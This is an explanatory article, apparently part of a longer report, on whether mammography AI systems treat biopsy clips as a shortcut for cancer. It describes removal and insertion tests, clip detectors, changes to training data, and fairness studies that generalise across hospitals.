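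### Comparing exams with and without clips

The simplest test compares a model's results in women with and without clips, as Ambinder and colleagues did at Johns Hopkins. A hospital can run this test on commercial software because it requires only the scores, the outcomes and a record of who has a clip. The result is useful whether the software reacted to the metal or to a scar, because a false alarm leads to the same extra tests for the woman. The four checks that Tsue and colleagues applied to scanners and view markers would also work for clips.

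To better isolate the clip's effect, researchers could compare women who did and didn't receive a clip after a benign biopsy. Matching the two groups for age, breast density, type of lesion and time since the biopsy would remove many other differences. But radiologists don't place clips at random. If they place them more often when the needle has removed the whole lesion, the women with clips will have less abnormal tissue left, and the comparison will understate the clip's effect.

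### Heat maps and concept analysis

A heat map with a hot spot on an isolated clip would be suspicious, but when the clip lies inside a lesion, the map can't show which of the two raised the score. Many maps are also coarse. If each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of an image 2,048 pixels tall, it is about 4.5 mm wide on the detector assumed earlier, so a 3 mm clip and the tissue beside it can share a cell. Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, add that heat maps often highlight irrelevant areas such as dense tissue and miss small calcifications.

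Their alternative is to name the concepts that individual neurons, the units of a network, respond to. They collected 763 words and phrases, 369 of them about mammography. They used Mammo-CLIP, a model trained to match mammograms with radiology reports, to score how well each phrase fitted each image in a set. They then recorded how strongly each neuron responded to the same images and labelled it with the phrase whose pattern of scores was most similar to the neuron's pattern of responses.

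One neuron seemed to respond to breast implants. Salahuddin and colleagues tested it on 84 EMBED images, half of them with implants. Four of the five best-fitting phrases mentioned implants, and four of the five images with the strongest response showed one. The phrases are better evidence than the images because the matching used all 84 images, whereas five random images from this set would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time, which makes the image result weak evidence.

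The details of the labels can be misleading. One of the neuron's phrases was "peri-implant fluid", which a mammogram can't show, so the match probably depended on the word "implant". The network also hadn't learned any of six phrases about architectural distortion, a pulling of the tissue that biopsies and surgery can cause. The same method, applied to clips, might find a neuron for the metal but none for the scar, and so exaggerate the clip's importance.

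Like the clusters in Mirai, a neuron that responded to clips would show only that the network detects them. But in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that chest X-ray models whose features contained more information about a patient's age, sex or race tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they report. Information about clips in a model's features is therefore a good reason to test whether the model relies on them.

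### Removing and inserting an object

Limited literature searches found no published removal or insertion test on biopsy clips. The closest model for such a test comes from skin images. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used an archive in which coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. A network could therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole was benign.

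Nauta and colleagues trained a standard classifier on 80% of the images and edited images from the rest. They erased patches from benign images with an inpainting network, which fills a gap with plausible texture. They had trained this network on images without patches so that it would produce only skin. They also copied patches into malignant images, excluding cases where the patch covered part of the lesion. They then ran the classifier on each image before and after the edit, with a threshold of 0.4 for calling it malignant.

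The table shows the results for this classifier and for a second one, which they trained after erasing the patches from the training images.

| Edit | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign image | Average change in probability | 0.268 | 0.044 |
| Patch removed from benign image | Images that changed class | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Patch inserted into malignant image | Average change in probability | 0.462 | 0.206 |
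| Patch inserted into malignant image | Images that changed class | 69.5% | 33.5% |

Inserting a patch reduced the original classifier's sensitivity from 88.6% to 19.1%. Nauta and colleagues describe the 69.5% difference as a share of the malignant images that the classifier had got right, but it is a share of all malignant images. The patch made the classifier miss 78% of the cancers it had detected.

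The experiment also shows how much a comparison between groups can overstate an effect. The original classifier was right about 99.9% of benign images with patches and 53.7% of those without, a difference of 46 percentage points. Removing the patches lowered the 99.9% to 78.8%, so the patches account for 21 of those points. The remaining 25 must come from other differences between the two groups of images. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may appear more often beside moles that are easy to recognise as benign.

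To check that the editing wasn't responsible, they filled in random ellipses near the edges of images without patches. Most scores barely changed, although sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0%. Many of the larger drops occurred when the filling covered part of the lesion. A few occurred when it covered ruler markings, which are more common in malignant images and may be another shortcut. For the insertion test, they filled the same areas with skin instead of patches. The large drops disappeared, so the patches had caused them rather than the loss of the original skin.

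### What can spoil the test on a clip

Clips are harder to edit than patches at the edge of a photograph. Goldring and colleagues note that scar tissue is visible around clips. Erasing the metal leaves the scar and any remaining lesion in place, so the change in score measures the effect of the metal alone. Even if the change is small, the model may still be raising its score because of the scar or other traces of the biopsy. A gel plug needs a separate edit because it looks like a mass, not metal.

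Careless editing can lead researchers to overestimate a model's reliance on the clip. An inpainting network trained on normal breasts could replace scar tissue or calcifications beside the clip with healthy-looking tissue. The model's score would fall, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the clip.

Edits also leave traces, since filled-in tissue may be too smooth or its noise may not match the rest of the image. Schnitzler and colleagues describe a tomosynthesis "slinky artifact", a train of ripples that dense material such as metal creates. If the editor erases only the clip, the remaining ripples can still indicate where it was.

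An inserted clip avoids the problem of the old lesion because it can go into a breast that has never had a biopsy, but it is difficult to make it look real. In an unprocessed image, metal of thickness *t* multiplies the X-ray signal behind it by roughly *e*^(−*μt*), where *μ* depends on the metal and the X-ray energy. Researchers could apply this factor and then run the manufacturer's processing, so that the software sharpens the false clip as it would a real one. According to Goldring and colleagues, OPTIMAM contains unprocessed versions of some images. The clip must also lie at matching positions in both views of the breast.

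Clips rarely appear in tissue that has not been biopsied, and a network might respond to the metal only when a scar is also visible. Removing clips from images tests their effect in their real positions, while inserting them tests the effect of metal without a history of biopsy, so researchers would learn more by doing both.

Neither test shows why a clip raises the score. The network may have learned that clips correlate with cancer, or it may be confusing the clip with a calcification. If inserting a coarse benign calcification of the same size raised the score as much as the clip did, the second explanation would be more likely. Developers could get stronger evidence by training the same network on several versions of an archive, varying how often clips occur with cancer, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals and pneumonia.

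### A protocol for clips

A removal and insertion test could follow these steps:

1. Select cancer-free screening exams that show a clip from a benign biopsy, and record the clip's type and the date of the biopsy. Analyse exams with cancer separately.
2. Have a radiologist outline the clip in every view. A model that combines four views could otherwise detect it in a view that nobody edited.
3. Make two edited copies of each exam. In the first copy, fill in the clip. In the control copy, keep the clip and fill in an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the same breast, in tissue of similar density.
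4. Score the original and both copies with the same version of the software.
5. Calculate the paired difference in scores and count the exams that cross the recall threshold.
6. For the insertion test, take clip-free exams that match the others in age, density and scanner. Insert a clip into one copy, and make an edit of equal size without a clip in another.

Let *L* be the log-odds of the original score, *L*ᵣ the log-odds after removal of the clip, and *L*꜀ the log-odds after the control edit. Removing the clip lowers the log-odds by *L* − *L*ᵣ, and the control edit lowers them by *L* − *L*꜀. Subtracting the effect of the control edit leaves

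*D* = *L*꜀ − *L*ᵣ.

The original score cancels out, so the test compares two edited images, one with a clip and one without. This works if filling in the two areas has the same effect apart from removing the clip, so the control area has to resemble the tissue around the clip.

Suppose an exam scores 0.30 originally, 0.18 without the clip and 0.28 after the control edit. Then *D* = −0.94 − (−1.52), or about 0.57, and the clip multiplies the predicted odds of cancer by *e*^0.57, or about 1.8. This would be close to the real increase for women with benign breast disease if the model predicts long-term risk. It would be hard to justify in a detector for a screening population where cancer is no more common among women with clips. This comparison with real risk works only if the scores are probabilities. For a scale such as Transpara's 1 to 98, researchers could report only the difference in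 points.

A test can estimate the average of *D* precisely because each woman serves as her own control. If *D* varied between women with a standard deviation of 0.5, a sample of 400 would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.05, narrow enough to detect a 10% rise in the odds. The 0.5 is an assumption, and a pilot test would have to measure the actual standard deviation.

A clinic also needs to know how many women the clip affects. Researchers should count the exams that fall below the recall threshold when they edit out the clip, subtract those that rise above it, and do the same for the control edit. They should edit all the exams with clips, not only the flagged ones, because every edit changes scores slightly at random, and flagged exams can cross the threshold only by falling below it.

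At Johns Hopkins, 154 cancer-free women with clips had elevated scores, compared with about 66 expected if clips and biopsies had no effect. Erasing the clips from the images would help distinguish between the two main explanations for this excess. The number should fall to about 66 if the metal caused the whole excess, but stay near 154 if old lesions and scars caused it.

### Finding clips automatically

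To run this test on thousands of exams, a hospital would need software to find the clips. Schnitzler and colleagues built such a detector for surgical clips using a U-Net, a neural network that labelled each pixel as clip, calcification or background. The 922 training and 394 validation images included standard mammograms and 2D images reconstructed from tomosynthesis. The test images came from several institutions and three manufacturers' scanners, and two radiologists separately annotated 39 of them.

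Judged against the more experienced radiologist's annotations, the network found 38 of 44 clips. It also marked 17 places that weren't clips, so 31% of its clip marks were wrong. By the same standard, the other radiologist found 37 of 43 clips and made 9 false marks, so 20% of that radiologist's clip marks were wrong. The network's reported accuracy of 88.1% overstates how well it finds clips, because most of the correct answers counted in that figure are calcifications.

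The network labelled 12% of the calcifications as clips by this count, although the paper's abstract gives 17.4%. Schnitzler and colleagues suggest that some round calcifications looked like clips seen end-on, and that the network had no second view for comparison. Such mistakes could be serious in a removal test, because the software would erase calcifications that may be a sign of cancer, and the drop in score would look like proof of reliance on clips. A radiologist would have to check the outlines.

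All the images came from women with documented calcifications or surgical markings, so the results don't show how many false marks the network would make in ordinary screening exams. Schnitzler and colleagues expect it to detect biopsy clips but didn't measure this separately. The network shrinks each image to 512 by 512 pixels. With the x-ray detector assumed earlier, a 6 mm surgical clip is then about 11 pixels long and a 3 mm biopsy clip only about 5.

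### Changing the training data

The easiest way to weaken a correlation between clips and cancer is to drop the exams taken between a cancer biopsy and surgery, because developers don't need to label any clips. They lose images of known cancers, but far fewer than if they dropped all diagnostic exams. Dropping these exams doesn't help if the correlation comes from choosing cancer-free women who have never had a biopsy.

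Balancing clips across labels deals with both causes. In the hypothetical archive described earlier, clips appeared in 55% of cancer exams and 10% of cancer-free ones after the developers added 800 post-biopsy exams. The developers could equalise these shares by showing the network each cancer-free exam with a clip 11 times as often as one without, but the network might then memorise the repeated images. Or they could give each cancer exam with a clip one eleventh of its normal weight, but this would discard most of the information the extra cancers provided.

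Balancing also requires a record of which exams show clips, and errors in that record make the balance less accurate. Even a perfect record may not be enough if it lists only whether a clip is present. If cancer exams mostly show large new clips and cancer-free exams mostly show small old ones, the network can still use clip size to predict cancer.

Adding many cancer-free exams with clips to the training data is meant to teach the network that a clip can be harmless. Ambinder and colleagues recommend that manufacturers include more women with clips or earlier surgery. The results on circular skin markers in EMBED suggest that this could work, since a network trained on thousands of circles performed equally well with and without them. The new exams should cover many types of clip, as well as scars and gel plugs of different ages. Collecting them takes time, because a follow-up exam has to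 show that each woman remained free of cancer.

Developers could also overcorrect. If nearly all clips in the training data belonged to cancer-free women, a clip would become a sign of health, as the coloured patches did in skin images, and the model could miss a new tumour beside an old clip. Developers therefore also need cancers with clips, preferably cancers found in breasts that still contained a clip from an earlier benign biopsy.

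### Leaving out or erasing clips

Goldring and colleagues advise developers either to remove images with implants or medical devices from the training data or to put them in a suitable separate subset. Removal is simple, but if developers also exclude women with clips from testing, nobody will know how the model performs on them. At Johns Hopkins, that would have left out at least one woman in ten. With a separate subset, developers could still report results for these women.

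Covering each clip with a black or grey box keeps the woman's images in the dataset, but the box appears only where there was a clip, so a network can learn from the box whatever it would have learned from the clip. The box can also hide disease. A box that extends 2 mm beyond a 3 mm clip on every side is 7 mm long, enough to cover a small recurrence beside the clip.

Filling in the clip with realistic tissue hides the same area as blanking it out, but leaves a less obvious trace. If a network learns to recognise the filling, Nauta and colleagues suggest also filling in random areas of other training images. They saw little sign in their experiment that the network had learned to do this.

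The larger problem was that Nauta and colleagues' classifier, retrained on images without patches, still changed its diagnosis in a third of malignant images when a patch was inserted. They think the unfamiliar object may have made its predictions unreliable. A mammography network trained on images without clips could be just as unpredictable when a real clip is present, with errors in either direction. The clinic would then have to erase clips from every new exam too, using a detector that might miss some and erase calcifications by mistake. Training on many real clips with balanced labels therefore seems better than erasing them.

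### Earlier mammograms, thresholds and warnings

Ambinder and colleagues suggest having models compare each exam with earlier ones, as radiologists and newer versions of Transpara already do. This can't help at a woman's first exam or at a hospital that lacks her earlier images. At the first exam after a benign biopsy, the clip is new, so a model that looks for changes could give it more weight.

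A clinic that can't change the model could raise the threshold for women with clips. This would reduce false positives, but the model would be no better at telling a clip from a tumour, so it would also detect fewer cancers. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for triangular markers, lowering the Johns Hopkins false positive rate for elevated scores from 6.2% to the 2.7% seen in other women would reduce sensitivity from 40% to about 26%. The software would give elevated scores to about five of the 20 cancers instead of eight. With so few cancers, this is only a rough estimate.

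A simpler option is for the software to warn radiologists that an elevated score is less reliable in a woman with a clip, and leave the decision to them. But radiologists might then dismiss correct marks, which already happens without a warning. Transpara had marked three of the 18 cancers that radiologists at Johns Hopkins missed, each with an intermediate score, and the radiologists hadn't recalled the women. A warning also wouldn't help with exams that a programme lets the software clear without a human reader.

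Ambinder and colleagues also propose allowing more marks per view for some groups of women, so that a mark on a clip or scar doesn't take the place of one on a tumour. Radiologists would then have more harmless marks to check. Ambinder and colleagues tested none of these remedies and write that their study doesn't identify a specific fix, because the cause of the false alarms is unknown.

### Whether a remedy works at another hospital

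A model that treats women with and without clips equally in one hospital may not do so in another. The best evidence on this comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied age, sex and race but not medical devices. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, some with ordinary training and others with one of several methods designed to reduce differences between groups. One method concentrates on the group with the worst results. Another adds a second network that tries to predict the patient's group from the model's features, and trains the model to prevent this.

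These methods worked well on new images from the same hospital. When detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary models had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Some of the corrected models closed this gap with a similar AUC. However, when recognising normal X-rays, models with more equal error rates had larger differences between groups in how well their scores matched the true probabilities.

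Yang and colleagues then tested the models on images from five other collections. For 16 combinations of a disease and a patient attribute, they checked whether models with a small gap in Boston also had a small gap elsewhere. In half the combinations, the Boston result was a poor or misleading guide. The relation was positive but weak in three, and in the other five it was reversed, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

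Models chosen because their features contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps elsewhere than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. For clips, this suggests training the network so that a classifier can't predict from its features whether a clip is present. But clips occur alongside scars and old lesions, so the network might also discard information about tissue that it needs to find cancer. Yang and colleagues similarly caution that when an attribute really affects disease, a model's reliance on it should match its true effect. A risk model that uses a clip as evidence of an earlier biopsy is comparable.

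Newer models trained on both images and text still have the general problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five collections of chest X-rays. These gaps were larger than those of radiologists.

*Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (Trafton, 2024) reports advice from one of Yang's collaborators that hospitals test outside models on their own patients and, where they have enough data, train their own. Differences in clip practice are another reason to test locally. The removal test suits this because the paired difference can be calculated without knowing who had cancer. A hospital could run it on old exams before it began using a detector, instead of waiting a year to count the false alarms, and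 repeat it after each software update.
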